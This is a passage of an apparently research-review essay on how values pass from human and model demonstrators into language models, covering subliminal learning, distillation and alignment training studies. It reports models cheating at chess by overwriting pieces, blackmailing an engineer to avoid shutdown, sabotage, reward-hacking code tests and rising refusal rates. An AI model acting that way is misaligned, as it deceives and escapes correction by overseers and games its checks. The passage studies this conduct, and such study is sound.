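Most traits in this research are simple preferences or biases. In *Subliminal Transfer of Positional Biases in Language Models*, a tendency to choose a particular letter in multiple-choice questions transferred in seven of eight models, by amounts ranging from less than 0.2 points to about 10. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) connected a student model that had learned from numbers to an image generator. The generator then produced the student's preferred animal more often than before, but preferences for a colour or style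 did not carry over.

Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues tested more complicated traits in *Beyond Owls* (2026). They trained a teacher model to count letters in strings of words, then had it answer 11,000 ordinary requests unrelated to counting or spelling. A student's letter-counting score rose from 27.3% to 44.1% after training on those answers, and to 59.8% when the researchers restricted both models' adapters to certain layers. Training on the original model's answers to the same requests made no difference. The ability did not pass to a different model, Nemotron, which scored 9.5% after training on the teacher's answers and 9.3% after training on the control answers.

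In another experiment, the teacher learned to predict the outputs of a small random neural network, a skill no model could have learned in pretraining. The student explained 38% of the variation in those outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher and 27% for a simple linear formula. This worked only when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities, since training on the finished text alone taught it only the format of the answers. The original model with a single trained vector added matched the student on familiar inputs but did much worse on new ones, so Blank and colleagues' account probably doesn't cover everything that can transfer.

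The result closest to the transfer of a value concerns cheating. Dubiński and colleagues steered a teacher to cheat at a computer chess game it could not win honestly, for instance by overwriting the positions of the pieces, and then had it continue lists of numbers. Students trained on its probabilities for those numbers tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for students of teachers that had not been steered to cheat. This change in conduct is more relevant to values than a favourite animal is, but the researchers tested it in only one game, so the result doesn't show that the students had become generally dishonest.

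### What this means for human demonstrators

Cloud and colleagues' theory gives no reason to expect subliminal learning from people. A human engineer shares no starting weights with the learner, so there is no Δ_T for the learner to move towards. The weak transfer between different models is further reason to doubt it, since two language models have far more in common with each other than either has with a person.

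The log-linear account doesn't rule out human demonstrations passing on traits they don't show. The score depends only on the text and the model that reads it, so a person's repairs can lean towards a trait just as a teacher's numbers can. The Stack Exchange experiment is some evidence for this, because it shows that answers written by people can push a model towards a trait the answers don't mention. But a model had searched the data for pairs that favoured owls, and there is no reason to think that their writers liked owls. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether people's own priorities consistently tilt their work towards a trait, and none of these experiments had human teachers with known traits.

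If the reporting engineer's candour affected routine repairs, it would probably be through details such as fuller comments or clearer error messages. The learner might associate these with candid people, much as it can associate "reverence" with Catholicism. A careful reader could in principle find such signs, so this would be closer to inferring character from faint clues than to learning a love of cats from numbers.

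Before training a learner, a researcher could take only the tickets without stray faults, score both engineers' repairs for an instruction such as "You always tell people about problems you notice", and compare the averages. A consistent difference would mean that the repairs contain something the model associates with candour. Training would still be needed to find out whether a learner acquires the trait.

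The risk is easier to establish when the demonstrator is a copy of the learner's own model, given a different instruction or some extra training. Transfer is strongest in that case, and Zhao and Zhong found it with Python code, which is close to the engineers' work. However, they measured colour preferences, and nobody has yet tested whether routine code can pass on a trait like candour.

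## Tracing a model's values to the data and the people who made it

A developer who wants to know why a finished model is unusually candid would have to trace that trait to the training data, and then trace the data to the people who made it. The first step is hard because researchers can only partly predict what a dataset will teach, and the second is hard because most datasets come with little information about their makers.

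### Who makes the demonstrations

To train InstructGPT, a 2022 predecessor of ChatGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write demonstrations for roughly 13,000 prompts and rank the model's answers. About half of the 19 who answered a voluntary survey described themselves as Southeast Asian. OpenAI acknowledged that the model was learning the preferences of the contractors, who worked under its instructions, rather than those of people in general.

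Developers have since begun paying doctors, lawyers and programmers for their work. The recruiting company Mercor said in October 2025 that it paid more than 30,000 experts a total of over $1.5 million a day. Some of this work is grading answers or writing marking schemes, so these figures don't show how many demonstrations professionals write.

Ordinary users also contribute to training data, but they often write only the requests. In WildChat, a widely used public dataset of real conversations between people and a chatbot, the chatbot wrote the answers, so it is the demonstrator.

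Other models now write many demonstrations. Olmo 3, a family of models from the research institute Ai2, has fully public training data. According to Google DeepMind, Olmo 3's reasoning demonstrations came from two Chinese models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. Anyone can read these demonstrations, but the people whose work and ratings shaped QwQ and R1 are much harder to trace.

### What dataset records leave out

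The Data Provenance Initiative, a research group that traces the origins of training data, audited more than 1,800 text datasets in 2023. Although licences have legal consequences, popular hosting sites gave none for over 70% of the datasets, and the licences they did give were often wrong. Records rarely describe who the annotators were, what they earned or what instructions they followed.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) shows that fuller records are possible. Participants completed a survey about themselves and their preferences, then talked to language models and rated the answers. The dataset links each rating to the rater's survey. The paper also reports that participants earned £9 an hour and spent an average of 70 minutes on the task.

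Even this much detail might not distinguish the engineer who reports faults from the one who stays silent, since both could be the same age, live in the same town and earn the same salary. To tell them apart, a developer would have to record how they behave, for instance by planting a few stray faults and noting who mentions them.

The origin of a dataset can affect a model's stances even when developers use the data only to teach the model to follow instructions. *Value Drifts* compared models trained on WildChat with models trained on Alpaca, a collection of artificial tasks and answers. On immigration, WildChat raised one small Llama model's probability of a neutral answer by 38 percentage points within about the first tenth of training. Alpaca raised it by only 1 point but made supportive answers 15 points more likely. These shifts matched the most common stances in the data. Among the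 examples the researchers sampled on related subjects, 72.3% of WildChat's were neutral and 67% of Alpaca's were supportive.

The models therefore seem to have learned stances that were visible in their data. The researchers trace WildChat's neutrality to GPT-3.5, which wrote answers in the dataset and tended to avoid taking sides. But WildChat and Alpaca also contain different requests, so comparing them doesn't isolate the demonstrator's effect.

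When a dataset mixes the work of several groups, the largest may have more than its share of influence. Liu and colleagues, who trained the paired teachers with opposite survey answers, also trained models on mixtures of two groups' answers. If a share p of the examples came from the larger group, they defined

amplification = agreement with the larger group − p

When answering directly on questions that the training had covered, every model gave the majority group's answer more often than that group's share of the training data. For example, a model trained on a dataset with 70% of its answers from one group would give that group's answer more than 70% of the time. Letting the model reason before answering removed much of the excess.

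### One model at every stage of training

Olmo's public data and training code let researchers look for the training stage where its values change. A researcher at Goodfire, an interpretability company, told Ai2 that the team could change one part of the training and measure the effect against the official models, without guessing which part was responsible.

*Where Do LLM Values Come From?* (2026), the most detailed study of Olmo's values, used 43,960 queries to test the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 after each stage of training. Each query set two values against each other, drawn from a list of 265 that included playfulness and sensitivity to mental health. For every query, Claude Opus 4 wrote sample answers that ranged from strongly opposing each value (0) to strongly favouring it (6). A model used these samples to score Olmo's answer for both values, and the value with the higher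 score was counted as the one Olmo favoured.

The researchers then gave each value a score s using the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of ranking players from the results of their matches:

P(value i beats value j) = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(sᵢ) + exp(sⱼ))

A value that scores one point more than another should win 73% of their matches.

Olmo's values changed most during instruction fine-tuning and preference training, which teaches a model from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. They changed less during fine-tuning on reasoning demonstrations, and least during reinforcement learning. The researchers suspect that reinforcement learning had little effect because it rewarded only answers that a program could check.

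Instruction fine-tuning included examples written to teach safety, and it strengthened protective values such as responsiveness to trauma. Preference training then weakened those values, and Olmo learned during this stage to validate a user's psychosis.

In *Value Drifts*, by contrast, ordinary preference training hardly changed a model's stances. Google DeepMind found that versions of Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro with only pretraining and supervised fine-tuning scored much like the finished models on safety tests, though it warns against assuming the same of other model families. Olmo may have changed more during preference training because the pairs of answers it was trained on differed more in values.

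Many of Olmo's changes may also be a single change counted several times. For some values, the sample answers that most favoured them were refusals. A model could show great respect for intellectual property, for instance, by declining a request. If training makes a model refuse less, its scores for all such values fall together, even if nothing else has changed.

The same problem affects comparisons between companies' models. Values whose best sample answers were refusals tended to rank high in Claude models and low in Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. The researchers wrote a second version of the test without refusals, but safety-related values still tended to rank high or low together. This might reflect a general concern for safety or some other trait that the second test failed to remove.

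### Predicting values from the data

The researchers also tried to predict how a dataset would change a model's values before training on it. For each demonstration, they compared the model's internal activity on the demonstrated answer with its activity on the answer it would naturally have given. They then calculated

predicted change in v = average of [h(demonstrated answer) − h(own answer)] · d

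Here h is the internal activity and d is the direction in it that represents value v. For preference training, the method uses the difference between the preferred and rejected answers. It predicts only which values will rise or fall relative to the others, not by how much.

This formula predicts no change when demonstrations match what the model would have written anyway. Routine repairs might therefore teach a capable model little about values, while the reporting engineer's notes could teach it more if the model would normally have stayed silent.

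The predictions correlated positively with the real changes in most cases, and using 1% of a dataset gave much the same predictions as using all of it. *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, a shorter account of the work by Sun, Conmy and Engels, reports a rank correlation of 0.741 for preference training. But they found that most of the change came from Olmo becoming less likely to refuse, so their method may have predicted only that trait well.

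The method failed on a dataset meant to teach harmlessness. It predicted that Olmo would become safer, because the preferred answers were safer than the rejected ones. Olmo instead became less safe, because even the preferred answers were less safe than its own. The same data might have improved a model that started out less safe.

The study found changes in values after training on narrow subjects, but most of that data was flawed. Three of the datasets contained the bad medical, financial and sports advice that researchers had written to study emergent misalignment, and a fourth contained buggy code. Another trained a Gemma model to answer as though its user were female. These results don't show that training on competent work in a narrow subject would have a similar effect.

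Reading the training data may not be enough to predict how it will change a model's values. Training Olmo on buggy code weakened some of its safety-related values. A method that compared only the meaning of the texts did not predict this, but a method based on a model's internal activity predicted it moderately well.

A developer might also want to know which other values will change when training teaches a particular one. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, studied 66 values from the constitution that Anthropic wrote for Claude. They trained four models on one value at a time, using demonstrations in some runs and preference pairs in others, and tested them on conflicts between values. If a model sided with some other value in a share a of the conflicts before training and a′ afterwards, the effect on that value was

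(a′ − a) / (1 − a) if the share rose

(a′ − a) / a if it fell

A rise from 40% to 70%, for example, gives 0.5, because training closed half of the remaining gap.

Similarity between the written descriptions of two values hardly predicted these effects, with a correlation of 0.05. Similarity between the models' internal representations of the values predicted them better, with a correlation of up to 0.45, although the maximum possible for any such measure was about 0.89. A developer therefore can't tell from the words "candour" and "thoroughness" whether teaching a model one will also teach it the other.

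### Ratings from people in four countries

Two researchers used PRISM in an informal experiment to test whether people's values reach a model through their ratings. They selected about 600 pairs of answers from raters in each of four countries (the United States, the United Kingdom, Chile and Mexico). They used only conversations in which participants had not been asked to discuss values or controversial subjects. They trained four copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, each to prefer the answers that raters in one of the countries had scored higher.

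The researchers compared the copies' answers with people's answers to 2,556 questions from international opinion surveys. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, all four copies scored about 0.74 for American and British opinion and between 0.70 and 0.72 for Chilean and Mexican opinion.

On average, the American copy matched its own country better than the other three countries by 0.022, and the British copy by 0.021. But every copy matched those two countries best, so these small advantages don't suggest that the raters passed on their values. The Chilean and Mexican copies matched their own countries worse than the others, by 0.033 and 0.016. None of the four differences was statistically reliable.

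The raters may have had a slight effect on style. The American copy used more colons and the British copy more question marks. However, a program using 22 such features to tell the two copies' writing apart was right only 52.7% of the time, close to guessing.

This is weak evidence against transfer from people to models, because the model was tiny, there were only 600 pairs, and people from one country hold many different values. In addition, models wrote both answers in each preference pair and the raters only scored them, so the pairs didn't demonstrate how a British or Mexican person would have done the task. To test human demonstrators, researchers would need answers written by people in each country.

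### When the demonstrator is a model

A model's priorities reflect its developer's choices, its raters' judgements and its training data. Someone who uses Claude's repairs as demonstrations may therefore pass on some of Anthropic's decisions about how Claude should behave, along with the preferences of people who rated its answers. A single model can also write every example in a dataset, so its quirks can appear throughout, whereas one person's quirks have less influence when 40 contractors write the examples.

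Google DeepMind researchers tested the effect of changing the teacher while keeping the requests the same. They took 10,000 requests from Olmo's training data and collected answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1, along with the original answers from QwQ and R1. They fine-tuned a pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on each set, then checked each resulting model for three traits of the finished Gemini: doubting that the year was 2026, resorting to blackmail in a contrived scenario, and expressing distress when a user kept telling it that it was wrong.

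The first two traits depended on the teacher. They persisted after training on Gemini's answers but not after training on the original ones. Across the three named teachers, the more a teacher showed a trait, the more its students tended to show it. But distress depended more on which requests the researchers used than on the teacher.

Deleting the 734 examples in which an answer mentioned a date had almost no effect on the student's confusion about dates. The confusion went away when the researchers instead kept those examples and replaced Gemini's answers with the original ones. They found the same pattern for blackmail with 540 role-play examples. After the deletions, the student apparently still learned both behaviours from related behaviour in the remaining answers.

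Nobody had altered these teacher models for the experiment, which makes the result especially relevant to real training. It is less clear what the result shows about values. Doubting the date isn't a value, and the researchers think the student blackmailed people because it had learned Gemini's inclination to role-play. If they are right, a work habit led to behavior that looks like a moral failing.

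Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, tested a priority more directly. They trained two copies of Qwen3-32B on 22 short scenarios, one to accept harm to people in pursuit of a goal and the other to avoid it. They then tested both copies on cases in which a business aim conflicted with human safety. The copy trained to accept harm avoided it in 25% of cases, and the copy trained to avoid harm did so in 56%.

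Both teachers then answered the same science and reasoning questions, none of which concerned safety. Tang and Yen kept only the questions that both teachers had answered correctly and trained separate student models on each teacher's answers. The table shows how often two of the students avoided harm, and how the gap between them changed when the researchers excluded certain words from the loss.

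| Student | Taught by harm-avoiding teacher | Taught by harm-accepting teacher | Gap | Gap with words excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.7% | 31.0% | 27.7 points | 19.6 points |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 51.5% | 28.1% | 23.5 points | 9.5 points |

The excluded words made up about 2% of the answers. They appeared where the two teachers would have continued differently, and many were ordinary words such as "how" and "rather". Excluding the same number of other words did not consistently reduce the gap.

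This study is much closer to the two engineers' experiment than a survey of opinions is, because Tang and Yen tested what the students chose to do. The two Qwen students scored within two percentage points of each other on new questions, as did the two Granite students, so differences in ability probably don't explain the gap.

The students may not have learned concern for people as such, because those taught by the harm-avoiding teacher also became more cautious when only property was at risk. The two kinds of student also didn't differ consistently in how often they complied with harmful requests. The effect was weaker with Mistral teachers, whose Granite students hardly differed at all. Tang and Yen deliberately made their teachers different, so the size of the gap doesn't show how much two ordinary teachers would change a student.

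### Companies that learn from one another's models

Distillation between companies became a political dispute in 2026. In February, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that in September three American security agencies made similar accusations against companies including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

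AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. The review found that Chinese organizations were using increasingly sophisticated methods to train models on the output of leading American ones. Reuters also reported that an American official said Washington considered this practice the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

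Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reports that prominent American developers now also base products on open Chinese models. If values pass from teacher to student, they could move in both directions between American and Chinese models, and eventually through several models whose developers never dealt with one another.

Researchers can sometimes identify which teacher model a student model was trained on from the student's writing. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) reports that students repeated their teachers' characteristic sentence patterns in both mathematics and conversation, even after the researchers removed formatting markers. These patterns can help show where a model's training data came from, but a student could copy a teacher's sentence patterns without sharing its priorities.

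Comparisons of finished models are also hard to interpret. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compared a model distilled from a reasoning teacher with an ordinary instruction-tuned one. On harmless prompts, the distilled model produced stereotypes 10.5% of the time, compared with 4.9% for the ordinary model. It also refused 32% of harmless moral questions, compared with 0.5%. But when the prompt included three examples of protecting private information, the distilled model leaked such information in only 5.1% of cases, compared with 22.4%. To attribute these differences to the teacher's values, researchers would also need to compare models distilled from different teachers.

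Anthropic mainly worries that models copied from Claude will have its abilities without its safeguards. But Tang and Yen's results suggest that if a company trained a model on Claude's answers to science questions, the model might pick up some of Claude's caution, though not its refusals.

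## Showing the right action compared with explaining or rewarding it

A developer who wants a model to have a particular value can add the reasons for the demonstrator's actions to the demonstrations, or reward the model's own attempts when they express that value. Anthropic and OpenAI have both tried such methods on their own models, and their results help show how much of a value a model can learn from recorded actions alone.

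### Declining to misbehave, with and without reasons

In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes misbehaved badly in fictional test scenarios, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to train Claude not to do this. In tests where the model had a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime, Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 22% of cases on average.

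The team first tried demonstrations of the right action. They generated scenarios similar to the tests, in which an assistant had a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. They collected the model's own responses and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant did not misbehave. Fine-tuning on these transcripts only reduced misconduct to 15%.

They then collected new responses with an extra instruction. They got the best results when they told the model to oppose deception, argue openly against rules it found unjust and leave final decisions to people. The team removed the instruction before training and again kept only the well-behaved responses. These contained much more discussion of the assistant's ethical obligations, and training on them reduced misconduct to about 3%. The team repeated some of the comparisons with 8,000 transcripts in each set and got similar results,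 so the amount of data doesn't explain the difference.

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons matter more than the actions. But the experiment doesn't fully separate the two, because the plain responses also gave some reasons. In one, an assistant that inspects fishing boats refuses to sabotage a rival system because doing so "would compromise my integrity". The extra instruction also seems to have changed what the assistant did. In the published example, the assistant plans to document the situation and object through proper channels, which goes further than declining to cheat. A cleaner test would delete the reasons from these responses and leave the actions unchanged.

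The plain demonstrations may also have had little effect because they came from the model itself. Claude already behaved well in 78% of cases, so its own good responses were close to what it would have written anyway. The method that researchers used to predict Olmo's values from its training data would predict only a small change from such responses. Plain demonstrations might teach more if they came from a demonstrator who behaved better than the learner.

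The circumstances of an action also affected the result. Misconduct fell further when the team trained the model on well-behaved responses given after an instruction to "stop at nothing". The persona formula can explain this. Few characters would behave well after such an instruction, so good behaviour is stronger evidence of good character.

Reasons could similarly help separate motives that lead to the same action. A reader could not tell from the reporting engineer's notes whether the engineer cared about users or wanted to please a manager. Suppose an engineer who cares about users mentions the harm to them in 60% of notes, and one who wants to please the manager does so in 20%. Each note that mentions the harm triples the odds that the engineer cares, and three such notes multiply them by 27. If a developer deleted the reasons from every note, the notes would not change the odds. But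 reasons help only as long as people who want to please a manager don't learn to write what a caring engineer would.

Models can learn to talk this way without acting accordingly. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) examined 13 language models and found that nearly all of their moral explanations used the language of the most mature stages of human moral development. In some models, the explanations did not match the choices. The paper calls this "moral ventriloquism" and suggests that training in good behaviour causes it, though it has only correlational evidence. Anthropic's result is less open to the objection that Claude only learned what to say, because its tests measured what Claude did, although in fictional scenarios.

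### Advice on other people's dilemmas

In the team's most efficient training set, users described difficult situations in which they could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting around oversight, and the assistant advised them. The set contained no misconduct for the assistant itself to avoid. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks how far to relax a limit on automatic defences that act without human approval. The assistant won't choose a figure, because it thinks the grid's operations staff, its executives and perhaps its regulators should decide. It then suggests ways to speed up human approval.

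| Fine-tuning data | Size in tokens | Misconduct in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Assistant declines to misbehave | 30 million | 15% |
| Assistant declines and discusses its ethics | 30 million | about 3% |
| More data of the same kind | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on three million tokens of advice matched the best result from a dataset 28 times as large. The model trained on advice also did best overall on a broader automated check for misconduct. In its training conversations it only gave advice, while the tests required it to act on its own with tools, so what it learned transferred beyond the training task. But the team had given the model that wrote the dilemmas a summary of the behaviour they wanted to prevent, so the advice was more targeted than ordinary work that happens to have an ethical side.

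It seems that two sets of plausible advice on the same questions can have very different effects. As a last step, Claude rewrote each response to fit the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution for Claude. When the team left out this step, the misconduct rate was 19%, barely better than with no training. Leaving out an earlier step that improved the users' questions raised it only to 2%. Reasons alone do not seem to be enough, since the unrewritten responses presumably contained them too. Those responses were also advice on ethical dilemmas, and Claude had been told to follow the constitution when writing them.

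A good score on the original tests can also be misleading. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the work, reports that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of runs, while every model from Claude Haiku 4.5 onwards had a perfect score. Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 had trained on scenarios like those in the tests. Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5, which had not trained on those scenarios.

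### Stories, documents and the cause of the misconduct

Kutasov and colleagues also tried explaining good conduct without demonstrating it in conversation. They trained a pretrained model on artificial documents about the constitution, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, and on stories in which an AI behaves well. The stories gave the character's reasons and feelings as well as its actions, and none was specifically about blackmail. With a large set of both, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. These figures aren't comparable with the earlier ones because they count only blackmail and come from a model at an earlier stage of training.

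The researchers don't know which features of the stories matter. They wrote roughly 12,000 stories that showed psychological skills such as setting boundaries and handling self-criticism, but they think any stories about a kind and ethical AI might have worked. The model gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what it believes itself. Evidently, a model can learn about a character from documents faster than it learns to act as that character.

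An explanation can also change what a model learns from later demonstrations. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave models different documents about how they should behave, then fine-tuned them all on the same examples. The models came to hold different values depending on how the documents had explained the behaviour in those examples.

Anthropic's improvements lasted through later reinforcement learning, but OpenAI found that the effects of its documents mostly disappeared after reasoning training. One likely reason is that Anthropic's reinforcement learning in this experiment rewarded harmlessness, while OpenAI's included no safety training.

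This difference also matters for Anthropic's account of why Claude had misbehaved. The researchers considered whether safety training had accidentally rewarded misconduct, training in abilities such as coding had produced it as a side effect, or safety training had left a gap that Claude filled with behaviour from pretraining. If the second explanation were correct, training on ordinary tasks would have made Claude's conduct worse.

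Kutasov and colleagues favour the explanation that Claude misbehaved because of a gap in its safety training. That training had consisted almost entirely of conversations without tools, while the tests gave Claude tools and let it act on its own. Improving either the safety data or the training documents reduced misconduct, even with the rest of the training unchanged. Claude also misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI another name, as if it were playing an AI character from fiction. Conduct improved during reinforcement learning, even in a model that had not been trained on the new documents.

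This evidence weighs more against the idea that misconduct comes from accidental rewards than against the idea that it is a side effect of ability training. Reinforcement learning that targets harmlessness can't show whether training on coding or mathematics would make a model behave worse. If better safety data fixes the misconduct, that doesn't show what caused it either, because the data might counteract a side effect of ability training just as well as it fills a gap in safety training.

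### Acting on a norm and judging others by it

*NormGym* compares action with judgement in a much simpler setting. A newcomer moves around a simulated café where the others follow an arbitrary hidden rule, such as leaving only by the left door. Anyone who breaks the rule gets a red mark that everybody can see. The newcomer has 200 steps to work out the rule before the test begins.

Even strong models' stated beliefs about a rule hardly improved after they saw others follow it. Those beliefs improved more after the models saw someone else break the rule, and most after they broke it themselves. GPT-5.6 Sol once kept a false belief even though 173 moves by other characters contradicted it. The same model completed the task without breaking the rule in 44.0% of runs when it had to infer the rule, and in 90.7% when the researchers told it the rule. These models learned from context, without any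 change to their weights, but the result shows how much stating the rule directly can add to examples of compliance.

In the study's training experiment, a model with 4 billion parameters first imitated successful runs that broke no rules and then received rewards for choosing compliant actions. This nearly doubled its task completion, but it finished the task without a violation in only 2.0% of runs. Another copy spent half of its reward training judging whether other characters' moves broke the rule. It completed the task about as often, but finished without a violation in 13.7% of runs.

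Those two rates correspond to one success and seven successes in 51 runs. If the training methods were equally good, a gap at least this large would still appear by chance about 6% of the time. The model that practised only judgement never achieved joint success, but it had also skipped the imitation stage, so its failure doesn't show that judgement is useless by itself. None of the training made the models much better at learning from other characters' behaviour. *NormGym* therefore only tentatively supports the idea that judging conduct teaches a norm better than practising it. It clearly shows that compliant examples can make a model much better at a task while hardly improving its compliance with an unfamiliar norm.

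### Rewarding the trait

In reinforcement learning, what a model learns depends on what the grader rewards. The method in *NormGym* has the model write several responses to the same prompt and gives each one an advantage:

advantage = its own reward − average reward of the other responses

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Here, a response's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of the other responses. Suppose a model writes four correct repairs for a ticket with a stray fault, and only one response mentions the fault. If the grader only gives one point for a working repair, every response has an advantage of zero, and the model learns nothing about reporting faults. If the grader adds a point for mentioning the fault, the response that mentions it has an advantage of 2 − 1 = 1, and each of the others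 has 1 − 4/3 = −1/3.

In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, OpenAI researchers Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded good traits directly. They had a language model write realistic conversations that tested 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, in 12 fields such as health, law and engineering. Each conversation had its own criteria for a good response. In one conversation, a user can't find a medical study that the assistant cited earlier and asks whether it exists, and a good response withdraws the claim.

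The conversations made up 5% of the model's reinforcement learning data, and the rest was standard. On 44 of 53 separate evaluations of safety, honesty and usefulness, it did better than a model given the same total amount of training on standard data alone. Thirty of these improvements were statistically significant, and it did significantly worse on three evaluations.

Another model, trained only on conversations about health, did better on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health, 14 of them significantly. On programming tasks that a model could pass only by cheating, its score for not cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400. Good conduct learned in one field can therefore spread to others, much as bad conduct learned from bad medical advice can.

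In a control, Jagadeesh and colleagues also used the same conversations, with the same ethical difficulties, but rewarded the model for general helpfulness and following instructions. This produced no significant improvement on any of ten representative evaluations, whereas rewarding the traits improved seven of them. Exposure to situations that call for honesty was not enough to improve the results, at least when the grader didn't reward honesty itself.

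The trait-trained model also refused more often, with its refusal rate rising from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment evaluations and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday conversations. To check whether this explained the gains, the researchers compared only cases in which neither model refused. The trait-trained model still scored higher on 19 of 20 evaluations, by 0.110 on average. But seven of the 20 measured traits that the training had rewarded. On the other 13, the average gain was about 0.06, with almost no gain on a test of scheming and a test of deception in written reasoning. The training seems to have improved behavior beyond the rewarded traits, but by less than the headline figures.

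Training a model on traits may also help it withstand later training on bad examples. When the researchers fine-tuned the trait-trained model on bad medical advice, its score on a general test of misalignment fell by 0.08, compared with 0.36 for a model that had not yet been through reinforcement learning. The comparison can't show whether the traits or reinforcement learning in general made the difference.

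OpenAI's experiments show that good conduct can generalise when a developer chooses the traits, writes situations to test them and rewards the model for showing them. The models had no demonstrator to copy in this training, and the grading criteria described the desired behaviour explicitly, so the experiments don't show that task demonstrations pass on the demonstrator's conduct.

### What this implies for records of ordinary work

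Anthropic's plain demonstrations removed only about a third of the misconduct, even though they covered situations very like those in its tests and the team had selected every one for good conduct. Records that a developer selected for working repairs would contain far fewer ethical choices, so they might teach less about good conduct. OpenAI's control also suggests this, because rewarding helpful work did not make the model noticeably more honest.

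Emergent misalignment, in which narrow flawed examples can have broad effects, is a reason to doubt this inference, although Li and colleagues found that the harm is greatest on prompts close to the training data. Flawed examples may have a strong effect partly because a well-behaved model would rarely write them. If so, a careful expert's records might change a careless model considerably, even though Claude's own good responses hardly changed Claude.

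Real expert work also includes explanations and judgments. Programmers explain their changes in comments, and lawyers tell clients why they advise against a clause. A programmer who reviews a colleague's code judges someone else's work, as the models in *NormGym* did. If the reviewer writes that a change would delete customers' files without warning, the review shows a concern that the corrected code might not, and a developer who keeps only the code loses that information.

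Many of these reasons are purely technical, though. An engineer who cares about users and one who doesn't are about equally likely to comment that a loop runs too slowly. Even advice on openly ethical questions had little effect on Claude until the team rewrote it, so a developer can't assume that any explanation will work.

Researchers could test this with a version of the two engineers' experiment. They would train copies of one model on the reporting engineer's tickets in four forms: the repairs alone, the repairs with bare notes about stray faults, the repairs with those notes and an explanation of how each fault could hurt users, and the repairs with those notes and technical details as long as the explanations. If only the copy trained on the explanations became more likely to warn a tenant about a harmful clause, neither the act of reporting nor the length of the notes could account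 for the change.
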